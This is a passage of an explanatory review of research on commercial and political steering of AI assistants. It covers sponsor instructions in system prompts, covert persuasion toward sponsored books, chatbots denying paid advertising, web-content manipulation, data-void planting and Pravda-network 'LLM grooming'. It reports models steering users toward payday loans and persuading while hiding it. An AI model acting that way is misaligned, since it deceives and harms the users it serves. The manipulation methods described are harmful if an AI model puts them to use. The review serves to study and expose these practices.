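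In the other version, the user is short of money, for example because rent is due, a younger brother needs insulin, or the user has just gambled away all their savings. The sponsors are the payday lenders Advance America and SpeedyCash, which make expensive short-term loans to people who have few other ways to borrow. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended them in no more than 1 percent of its replies. Each of the other nine models did so at least 60 percent of the time, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next reached 100 percent when they answered with little or no reasoning.

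This is the most worrying result of the three experiments because a payday loan can trap somebody in debt, which is worse than overpaying for a flight. The prompt also gave the models an easy way to avoid promoting the loan, and only Claude consistently used it.

### A repeat with other models

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments in May 2026 with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The researchers ran 100 trials per model for each experiment, randomly varying the customer, the prompt and the use of reasoning. This gives a fair estimate for each model but only about eight trials for each combination.

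The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 percent for Phi-4-mini to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. The exact rates depend heavily on which model judges the replies. All ten models recommended the flight more often to richer customers. So the general pattern also holds for models that Wu and colleagues did not test.

Maier and colleagues also varied wealth and commission for GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate by at most 5 points, and not always upwards. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. Most of that increase came between $500 and $5,000, where the customer becomes able to afford the sponsored flight. The model's choice may depend more on whether the customer can afford the flight than on how much the extra cost would hurt them.

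Their claim to have matched one of the original numbers is unsupported. They compare their α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 with the 0.86 that Wu and colleagues report, but 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69 percent, while 0.86 is already a probability. The two groups also use different variables in their formulas, so even 69 and 86 percent aren't strictly comparable.

The payday loan result was even worse than in the original. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would also count as promotion. They read 30 replies at random and estimated the overcount at below 2 percent. That sample is too small to establish this, because even if it contained no warnings, the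 true share could be as high as 10 percent. The promotion rate would still be very high with an overcount of that size.

### What a user can do about it

Maier and colleagues then tested whether the customer could undo the steering. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message and left the sponsorship line in place. The table shows the share of replies that recommended the sponsored flight.

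| The customer's request | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

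The title of their paper credits the table, but the request that worked best also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. In a test with one cheap and one expensive flight, that instruction nearly determines the answer. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well on the open-weight models. Maier and colleagues didn't test a request for a table alone, so their results don't show whether the table helped at all.

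The request to disregard the sponsors is more informative because it cut the rate to 3.7 percent without mentioning price. This suggests that most of these models will drop a mild commercial instruction when the user objects. One exception was OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which still recommended the sponsored flight 13 percent of the time. Maier and colleagues attribute this to training that gives the system prompt priority over the user, which developers use partly to stop people from talking a model out of its rules. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser did not work reliably and had no effect on gemma-4-E4B.

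They also argue that users can lower the rate more than operators can. When they added a line to GPT-4o's system prompt instructing it to act only in the customer's interest, the rate fell from 45 to 26 percent. When the customer asked for a table and the cheapest flight, it fell to zero. This isn't a fair comparison, since the operator's line didn't mention price. An operator could also delete the sponsorship line.

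These requests help most when the user knows what to ask for. A traveler who wants the cheapest flight can say so, but a student choosing a laptop may want advice because price isn't the only thing that matters. No request helps if the website never shows the model the better option. Someone who needs money for insulin by tonight is unlikely to think of making such a request, which is why Maier and colleagues conclude that only the developer's safety training can deal with the payday loans.

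### Newer models and quieter methods

The companies have since replaced many of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, but newer models aren't reliably better. Larger and later models treated customers better in the Claude and Gemini families and worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. The two highest rates that Maier and colleagues measured, 81 and 73 percent, came from Qwen models released in February and April 2026.

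Whom a model is told to work for may matter as much as how new the model is. *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (Davood Wadi and Yu Ma, September 2026) varied whom a shopping agent acts for, according to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). The subtitle of Wadi and Ma's paper states the result, that "role assignment induces sponsorship bias". If so, the same model could give decent advice when it shops for a customer but biased advice when it works for the store.

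This is consistent with an earlier experiment, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah and colleagues, 2025), in which agents chose products for a user from a simulated store. A "Sponsored" tag made the agents less likely to pick a product, while a tag marking it as the store's overall pick made them much more likely to. These agents saw sponsorship as a label on the product and treated it as a reason for caution, whereas the models on the booking site mostly treated it as an instruction from their employer.

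Li tested a less direct method on a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, in which the sponsor influences only the question the assistant asks before any recommendation. Suppose one pair of headphones is better at what the user cares about most, and a sponsored pair is more comfortable. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Nobody lies in this conversation, but the question omits the feature the user cares about most. The user truthfully answers comfort, and a second model, which knows nothing about the sponsor, recommends the sponsored pair. In Li's example, that pair scores 0.53 for value to the user, while the other scores 0.76.

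With a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40 percent of 40 test cases. When Li told GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from one product but that it should stay helpful, the share stayed at 40 percent. When Li told the model to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's, the share rose to 70 percent. This change left the simulated users worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. The test was small and used invented users and very similar products, so the sizes of these effects mean little outside it.

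The mild instruction's failure is consistent with the small effect of commissions in the flight experiments. In these tests, telling a model that the company would profit from a sale had little effect, while asking it to favor the sponsor had a large one. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that models don't try to make money for their operators without being asked. But Li's mild prompt never asked for favoritism, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol would have refused the prompts Wu and colleagues used.

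An ad can also sway a model that nobody has asked to promote anything. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a November study of 12 models and 33 clinical cases written by physicians. The models chose a given drug in 35 percent of their answers without an ad and in 47.6 percent with a clearly labeled ad for it. *Реклама лекарства перед вопросом сдвигала выбор препарата у 12 чат-ботов* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian medical news report, adds that researchers placed the ad before the description of the patient and that the models mentioned the ad in only about a third of cases.

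The ad's 12.6-point effect seems to conflict with the shopping agents' tendency to avoid sponsored products. Perhaps a "sponsored" tag alone only warns the model, while an ad also gives it reasons to choose the drug. A company that let its assistant's model read the ads, which OpenAI says it doesn't do, could unintentionally shift the assistant's answers.

### Obedience and its limits

View from the Wing sums up the flight experiments as "LLMs follow instructions", which it considers good for safety. This view has a lot of merit, because a model that ignored its operator whenever it disagreed would be useless to businesses and harder to control. OpenAI's Model Spec approves of an assistant that steers a shop's customers towards the shop's own products, and a booking site that prefers its partner airlines isn't very different. Human travel agents have long earned commissions too.

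Obedience explains the first experiment well, but it doesn't explain some of the other results well. The payday loan prompt limited promotion to cases where it would benefit the user. When Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often in all but one case, frequently more than 90 percent of the time. The sponsorship line was still in the prompt, so the models had conflicting instructions, but the new one should have lowered the rate.

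The models also behaved very differently under identical instructions. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended the payday lenders, and it remained a usable assistant. How much a model favors a sponsor therefore depends partly on its training, and developers can change that behavior without making the model disobedient in general.

None of these experiments tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Grok as the public uses them. The researchers rented or downloaded the models and wrote the sponsorship lines themselves. The studies provide no evidence that any of the four companies gives its own assistant such a line, and OpenAI promises not to. The results apply more directly to businesses that rent a model and earn commissions, such as travel sites. Booking.com, Expedia and Trip.com all announced AI travel assistants or ChatGPT links in 2023, though the studies don't show that their prompts favor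 anyone. The experiments do show that an operator could get this kind of favoritism from most models with one sentence, so customers depend mainly on the operator's restraint.

To find out what a deployed assistant does, somebody would have to experiment on the product itself. The company could remove everything related to sponsors from the model's input in a random half of conversations and compare the recommendations. An effect as large as Grok's would show up within a few dozen answers. Reliably detecting a shift from 40 to 45 percent would take about 1,500 answers in each half, which is easy for a company with millions of users and feasible for a regulator. An investigator could make the same comparison for a travel site, given its system prompt and its list of commissions.

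Comparing recommendations would still miss influence over what users do next. Qiu and Mei point out that when a user later buys something the assistant suggested, an investigator has to estimate whether the user would have bought it anyway. That requires purchase records as well as conversations, and usually only the company and its partners have both.

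## Do people follow steered answers, and do they notice?

An assistant that favors a sponsor doesn't change what its users choose if they ignore its advice. To test whether people follow such advice, researchers randomly assign them to a steered or an ordinary assistant and compare what the two groups choose.

### Choosing a book

For their book-buying study, Salvi and colleagues ran two such experiments in January and February 2026, after registering their hypotheses and methods. The 2,012 American participants each chose a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. A random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The choice of model made no significant difference.

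The search page and the plain chatbot both put sponsored books first without arguing for them. In three other versions of the chatbot, the researchers told the model to persuade people to take a sponsored book. In one of these, people saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and each promoted book had a "Sponsored" label. In another, the researchers also told the model to hide what it was doing.

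| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
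| Chatbot that persuades and conceals it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

To measure detection, the researchers asked people afterwards whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. A person's accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. With the chatbot that simply persuaded, 22.3 percent of people noticed a bias, and about 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored, so average accuracy was 17.9 percent, as the table shows. Accuracy was low mainly because more than three-quarters of people noticed no bias.

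Replacing the search page with a plain chatbot raised sponsored choices by only 4.4 points, which could easily be chance. An assistant that lists paid products without arguing for them seems to sell about as much as a search page does. This gives some support to OpenAI's practice of keeping ads separate from the answer. The plain chatbot isn't an exact match for ChatGPT's advertising, though, because its sponsored books were unlabeled and appeared among the recommendations, while ChatGPT's ads are labeled and appear below the reply.

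Labels did little once the model itself was promoting the sponsored books. The labels and the warning together lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have had an effect, since the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The people with and without labels also took part two weeks apart, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But even a 12-point fall would leave almost half of people choosing a sponsored book, compared with about a quarter when the plain chatbot listed sponsored books first. Some of the models' replies presented the sponsorship as a sign of the book's quality.

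Concealed persuasion added 14 points to what the plain chatbot achieved, about 40 percent of what undisguised persuasion added, but concealment cut detection by almost half. A company more worried about exposure than sales might well accept the weaker effect.

### Whether people wanted the books they chose

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take one dollar in cash. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept the book, depending on the version, and none of the differences was significant. If the chatbot had only worn people down, those it persuaded should have taken the dollar more often, so Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real conviction.

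That may be too generous. The average book in the catalog cost $7.40, so roughly two-thirds of participants gave up a book worth several dollars for $1. Few people seem to have cared much about their choice in any version, so this is a weak test of conviction.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In all three persuasion versions, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. Some participants had picked an unsponsored book and had little reason to reconsider, so the drop was probably larger among people who had followed the chatbot's advice. People who had seen labels and a warning changed their minds as often as the rest. They already knew that the chatbot promoted certain books, but apparently this mattered more to them once somebody explained the experiment.

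### How the models persuaded

Salvi and colleagues also compared how the models described sponsored and unsponsored books within the same conversation. The models rarely made claims up outright, but they nearly always used superlatives for sponsored books and described them at greater length, by 67 words on average. They often added caveats to unsponsored books or described them briefly and flatly.

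People chose sponsored books most often in conversations where the model had cast doubt on the alternatives or described them dully, followed by those where it had tailored its pitch to the reader. Praise was not linked to people choosing the sponsored book, perhaps because the models praised almost every one. These correlations don't establish that the tactics changed people's choices, because the models adapted their tactics to each person and some people may have been easier to persuade from the start.

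A student buying a laptop, for example, might get a warm paragraph about the Dell and then a remark that the Lenovo is fine too, though some people find its screen dim. Every sentence could be true, so someone who checked the statements about the Dell would find nothing wrong. Much of the steering would be in what the assistant said or left out about the Lenovo.

The experiments involved only cheap books and a single session. Over months, users might come to trust an assistant more or learn to discount its advice. The researchers also picked the sponsors at random. A real advertiser would pay to reach people likely to want its product, which could make persuasion more effective.

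### Ads inside ordinary replies

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its replies while it helped with tasks unrelated to shopping, such as meal plans, stories and cover letters. The 179 participants thought they were assessing its personality. Some got no ads, some got unlabeled ads, and some got ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Half of each group used GPT-4o, and the other half used the weaker GPT-3.5.

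People rated GPT-4o's replies with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than its replies without ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Between 67 and 88 percent of the people who got ads noticed products or brands, but many didn't recognize them as advertising. One participant who saw the online course providers Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular.

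The label worked poorly here too. About half of the people shown it never noticed it, and only four clicked on it. About 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the ads instead, and many asked it to leave them out. Asking the chatbot isn't a reliable way to find out about ads, since one participant complained that it had denied being paid to advertise. In another conversation, the model put a sentence about the design tool Canva into a teacher's cover letter. When asked about advertising, many participants called such ads manipulative or intrusive.

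Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, so the differences in ratings are uncertain. The chatbot also advertised at every remotely relevant opportunity, which companies are unlikely to do. But this study and the later, larger one both found that people often mistake a paid recommendation for ordinary advice.

Where an ad appears in a reply also matters to people. In *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared replies that differed only in whether the ad came before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. Across more than 18,000 judgments covering 258 conversations, they generally preferred positions where the ad was harder to notice. When the ad carried a sponsorship label, their preference shifted towards the end of the reply, which is roughly where ChatGPT puts its ads. Companies that label their ads therefore have more reason to keep them out of the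 middle of the answer than companies that hide them. However, the annotators were judging finished replies, and people who need an answer may react differently.

### What people do after the conversation

All these participants knew they were in a study. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) followed people in ordinary life, using a panel whose members had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which measures how assistants present brands. They looked for cases in which an assistant recommended a brand to someone who had shown no interest in it during the previous week, and compared that person's next seven days with earlier weeks.

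After an assistant recommended a brand, the share of people who searched Google for it rose from 2.9 to 7.2 percent. Visits to the brand's website rose from 3.1 to 5.5 percent, and visits to its pages at online shops from 0.8 to 1.8 percent. When the assistant had only mentioned the brand in passing, searches rose by 1.8 percentage points instead of 4.3. Searches for competing brands that the assistant hadn't named rose by only 0.6 points, so a general interest in the type of product, such as running watches, doesn't explain the result.

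These effects are much smaller than those in the book experiment, but everyone in that experiment had to choose something. In ordinary life people don't act on most recommendations, and a few extra visitors in every hundred could still be worth a lot to an advertiser. As far as anyone knows, nobody paid for the recommendations. Iannelli and Ai couldn't see whether people bought anything, and they can't rule out that some people already had the brand in mind when they opened the conversation. Their figures indicate what a recommendation may be worth to a sponsor.

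### Political opinions

Political experiments usually measure people's views after they talk to a chatbot, and often before. For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave each a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or no partisan instructions. The participants did not know which version they had.

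In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the chatbot a first draft, discussed it and then made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

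The other task concerned subjects that few people have strong views on, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most people began by asking what the subject was, as they might ask a search engine. Their opinions often moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it was the other party's side. The partisan versions emphasized different considerations, such as the safety of citizens or a more equitable society, but their persuasion techniques weren't noticeably different from the neutral version's.

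*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of emphasis separately. All the chatbots used the same facts about US defense spending, but one appealed to pacifist values and another to economic conservatism. On average, the 336 participants moved in the intended direction. But over half of the liberals resisted the chatbot that argued for more spending, and some ended up further from its position than they had started. The study was exploratory, covered one subject and lost about a third of its original participants, so this backlash needs confirmation.

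### Slant without instructions

Fisher and colleagues told their models to be partisan. Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether a model's ordinary slant has the same effect, which matters because many tests have found that models lean left. In a preregistered experiment, 1,523 Americans gave their stances on proposals about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Most of them first discussed the proposal for three minutes with a model that leaned clearly left or right on that subject. The researchers gave some models a gentle instruction to argue one side and told the others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

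The instruction moved people's stances towards the side the model argued by 10.6 percentage points more than natural conversation did. Natural conversation had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, and the data were precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. So, at least in a single conversation, what an owner adds to a system prompt may matter much more than a lean the model picked up in training.

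This doesn't settle whether slant is harmless, because people use the same assistant for months and three minutes of use can't show whether tiny shifts add up. Fisher and colleagues also found that their neutral chatbot moved participants from both parties to the left on some of the obscure subjects. When people know very little about a subject, an ordinary explanation may be enough for them to form an opinion.

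### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model more persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement was on average 9.4 points higher among people the model had tried to persuade than among people who had no such conversation.

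Models were more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, as ten times as much computing in training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that apparently differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching one of the GPT-4o versions. A government or a campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to the largest models.

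The most persuasive of eight strategies was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as possible. But only 62 percent of the claims one version of GPT-4o made under this instruction were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the others. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Accuracy may have dropped because it is hard to make 25 claims in one conversation and get them all right.

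Personal information added only 0.43 points. This is modest evidence against the fear that assistants will exploit what people confide in them, although the models had at most a short statement of the person's views and some demographic details, not years of private conversations. In the book experiment, tailoring was associated with more sponsored choices. Perhaps knowing someone's tastes helps sell a novel more than knowing their age helps win an argument about rail fares.

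A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 percent of the original persuasive effect. The other political experiments described here measured opinions only on the day, and Salvi and colleagues didn't contact their book buyers again. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged seven turns over nine minutes, though they could have stopped after two. But they had signed up for a paid survey, and the researchers doubt that many people will choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for that long.

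Opinions in a survey are also easy to change. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested actions by instructing models to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim, and found that the models could do it. This kind of persuasion doesn't need to last, because a person only has to agree long enough to sign.

### How shopping and politics compare

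Steering had a larger effect on shopping choices than on political views. Telling a model to promote sponsored books moved 34 percent of people compared with neutral placement in the same chatbot, while telling a model to argue a political side moved stances by about 11 points. The measures differ, so the ratio means little, but a larger effect on shoppers makes sense. Most people have had years to form a view on gun control, but they have no opinion about a novel they have never heard of and lose nothing by picking it. The shopping chatbot also chose which books to show, so it controlled the options as well as the argument.

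A smaller shift can matter more in politics. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research in which the average campaign advertisement moved vote choice by between 0.7 and 2.3 points, depending on the race. If the effect held up outside an experiment, an assistant's owner who could move opinions by even a few points among millions of users would have more influence than most campaigns can buy.

More people seem to notice political bias. Of the people Fisher and colleagues gave a partisan chatbot, 54 percent said afterwards that it was biased, compared with the 22 percent who noticed bias in the persuasive bookseller. But some of the 54 percent may have been guessing, because Fisher and colleagues did not analyze how often people saw bias in the neutral chatbot. Political bias may also be easier to notice because people know what the two sides sound like, whereas nothing about a recommended book shows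 that someone paid for it.

### Whether knowing helps

In the study by Fisher and colleagues, people who noticed the AI's bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. People who said they knew more than average about AI were slightly less affected in some comparisons. Aldahoul and colleagues had five times as many participants and found no sign that familiarity with language models made a difference.

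*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested chatbots whose slant was fairly obvious. Its 705 participants rated their trust in news headlines, checked them with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot, and rated them again. The chatbots used sources from one side, marked in blue or red. Most people correctly perceived which way the chatbots leaned but still followed their verdicts. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, as much as it rose when the chatbot was right.

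A chatbot's politics mattered mainly when it confirmed a true headline that was awkward for the user's own side. Its confirmation then raised trust less if the user saw the chatbot as politically distant. Both chatbots gave correct verdicts at least 80 percent of the time, so trusting them was often sensible. The experiment shows that people will accept a verdict from a source they know is slanted, but it doesn't show how far a slanted chatbot could sway them if it regularly misled them.

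Warnings can work better than this suggests. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters claim. ChatGPT then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less, among people who had first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party, next to a picture of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. A milder warning without the picture reduced persuasion by 23 percent. Both warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general statement that models have biases which AI companies try to correct.

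People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. Here that left them worse off by the economists' standards, because the model had instructions to be truthful and was arguing for the expert view. A warning of bias makes people resist whatever the assistant argues, so a regulator could use one to protect voters, but a politician could just as easily use it to protect a false belief.

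The political warning's advantage over the labels in the book experiment may be smaller than it looks. Labels and a warning removed 5.7 of the 34 points that persuasion had added to book choices, or about a sixth, and the uncertainty around that figure easily includes 28 percent. Most of the persuasion survived in both cases. If the political warning did work better, one reason may be that it told people the assistant was working against them. A "Sponsored" label tells shoppers only that a company paid, and many may not mind. Salvi and colleagues didn't test a blunter message, such as one saying the chatbot had orders to talk down every other book.

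Knowledge seems to help most when people can turn it into an instruction to the assistant. Maier and colleagues found that, in the flight experiments, asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. None of the political experiments tested an equivalent, such as asking a partisan chatbot for the best case on each side. When Aldahoul and colleagues instructed a model to present both sides, people's stances did not change, but that instruction was in the system prompt, which users can't edit.

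## Can outsiders steer answers without paying the assistant's company?

A laptop manufacturer could get ChatGPT to recommend its laptop by paying the writer of a web page that ChatGPT reads. This could happen even if OpenAI kept its advertising business completely separate from ChatGPT's model.

The assistant's company earns nothing from this kind of steering and usually wants to stop it. Qiu and Mei therefore treat it as a platform security problem. They would address paid advertising through disclosure and a company's favoritism towards its own products through antitrust enforcement, although the user may see the same answer in all three cases.

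### How a web page becomes advice

When an assistant searches the web, it turns the question into search queries, fetches some pages, ranks them and puts the top passages into the model's input. The model writes its answer from these and may add links. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a review of 45 studies, expresses the chance that an answer cites a given page as a product:

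P(cited) = P(search) × P(retrieved | search) × P(cited | retrieved)

In one study, ChatGPT searched the web in only 42 percent of runs. Suppose 10 percent of those searches find a laptop maker's page, and the model cites the page in half of those cases. The page would then be cited in about 2 percent of all answers.

Advertising labels can disappear when an assistant uses web pages to answer a question. A news site that publishes a paid article about a Dell laptop may put "Sponsored" above the headline, but the model may receive only the paragraph about battery life. Even if the model receives the label, it can leave it out of the answer. A review site may also rank laptops by the commission it earns, and a seller may make up reviews from happy customers. In each case, the user reads only the assistant's own wording, which says that the Dell is best for long days away from a socket.

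Models don't seem very good at detecting conflicts of interest. In experiments that Martinez describes, models that had to choose between conflicting pages strongly favored those that addressed the question directly, often over those with scientific references or a neutral tone. A sales page called "The best laptops for students" meets that standard. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had found sponsored and self-promotional material behind answers about health and personal finance. He also mentioned a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44 percent of cases, cited a company's own blog post ranking that company first. PPC Land reports that search specialists had noticed the same pattern in Google's AI Overviews by May 2025.

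### Generative engine optimisation

Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimisation" in a 2024 paper. As Martinez recounts, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries and rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways. They measured that page's share of the answer, giving more weight to words near the beginning. Adding quotations raised the share from 19.3 to 27.2 percent, a relative gain of 41 percent. Repeating keywords, an old search engine optimisation trick, lowered it to 17.7 percent.

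This result is more limited than the general promise of up to 40 percent more visibility that marketers often base on it. The researchers had already given the page to the model, so they didn't test whether an assistant would find it. The five pages' shares also add up to 100 percent, so one page can gain only if others lose. With added references, the page in fifth place gained 115 percent while the page in first place lost 30 percent.

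Later tests were less favorable to marketers. C-SEO Bench (2025) tested 54 combinations of technique and subject area, and only three significantly improved results. The gains also shrank as more competitors used the same technique. SAGEO Arena (2026) included the search step that Aggarwal and colleagues had left out. Across 171,003 documents, rewriting the body of a page reduced its presence in the top 20 search results by about 9 percent and its citations in the final answers by 6 percent. In the laptop maker's case, a rewrite might raise the page's chance of being cited after retrieval from 50 to 70 percent but lower its chance of being retrieved from 10 to 7 percent. The page would still be cited in about 5 percent of answers.

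*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) presents AutoGEO, software that uses language models to work out which kinds of pages an assistant tends to use and then rewrites a page to match. Martinez reports that such systems sometimes achieve substantial gains, though mostly in tests where the researchers fixed the set of pages beforehand. In SAGEO Arena's tests, using AutoGEO to rewrite only the body of a page could reduce the page's visibility more than simpler rewriting did.

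Success may not last either. When researchers compared the pages that AI Overviews drew on two months apart, only 18 percent overlapped, compared with 45 percent for ordinary Google results. The evidence that optimizing pages brings more visitors is weaker still. One website's visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after it optimized some pages, but visits to the pages it hadn't changed also rose 3.5-fold, because ChatGPT was growing.

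Deliberate manipulation can still work. Nestaas and colleagues (2025) wrote web text designed to make the model favor an invented camera, which raised its recommendation rate from 34.0 to 59.4 percent. They controlled the pages, and the assistants have changed since. A real laptop maker would compete with thousands of reviews and with rivals using the same methods.

### Questions that only one page answers

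Influencing an assistant is much easier when nobody else has written about the subject. In 2026 Germain published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating this as fact. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that almost nobody searches for the topic, which makes it easy to dominate. A Business Insider reporter then tried to displace him with her own article and failed. Germain thinks his claim had an advantage by then because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false.

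A data void is a subject with little or no reliable information online. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who hears about a supplement in an online forum and asks an assistant whether it is safe for a child. If the seller has invented the name, the only pages about it may be the seller's own.

Researchers created 56 data voids (topics with little or no information online), published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31 percent of answers, and in 42.3 percent when it was on a site that search engines had indexed. Only 26.8 percent of the planted content that the assistants cited or used came with a warning. Wording the questions skeptically made little difference, though the study was too small to rule out smaller effects.

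All these questions contained the planted name or idea. A parent who asked which supplements are safe for children would probably never see the page. Real companies have the same problem. Martinez cites a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognized 99.4 percent of their products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3 percent of general queries. Anyone who wants to exploit a data void therefore has to get people to ask about the subject first. The assistant's answer then looks like independent confirmation of what they heard in the forum.

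### The Pravda network

Data voids are also central to a dispute about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but has few human readers; one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. They tested 15 false claims with three prompts each: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation (full report in AI Incident Database, 2025). Of the 450 answers, 48 percent debunked the claim and 18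 percent took no position. Fifty-six answers linked to the network's articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately flooding the web to influence AI models, a tactic known as "LLM grooming."

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less of this. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent, or 34 answers, referred to a Pravda site. Fourteen of those 34 answered NewsGuard's very specific prompts, and the other 20 answered prompts about details that only Pravda sites had covered. None of the answers to prompts about widely debunked claims referred to a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites because they can't find better sources.

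Much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent probably comes from differences in method. NewsGuard designed a third of its prompts to elicit misinformation, and it counted answers that repeated a false claim as misinformation even when they included a caution. Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts. Their study is small, though, and nearly all the references to Pravda it found came from Copilot. Neither figure shows how often ordinary users see such claims, because both teams asked only about known falsehoods.

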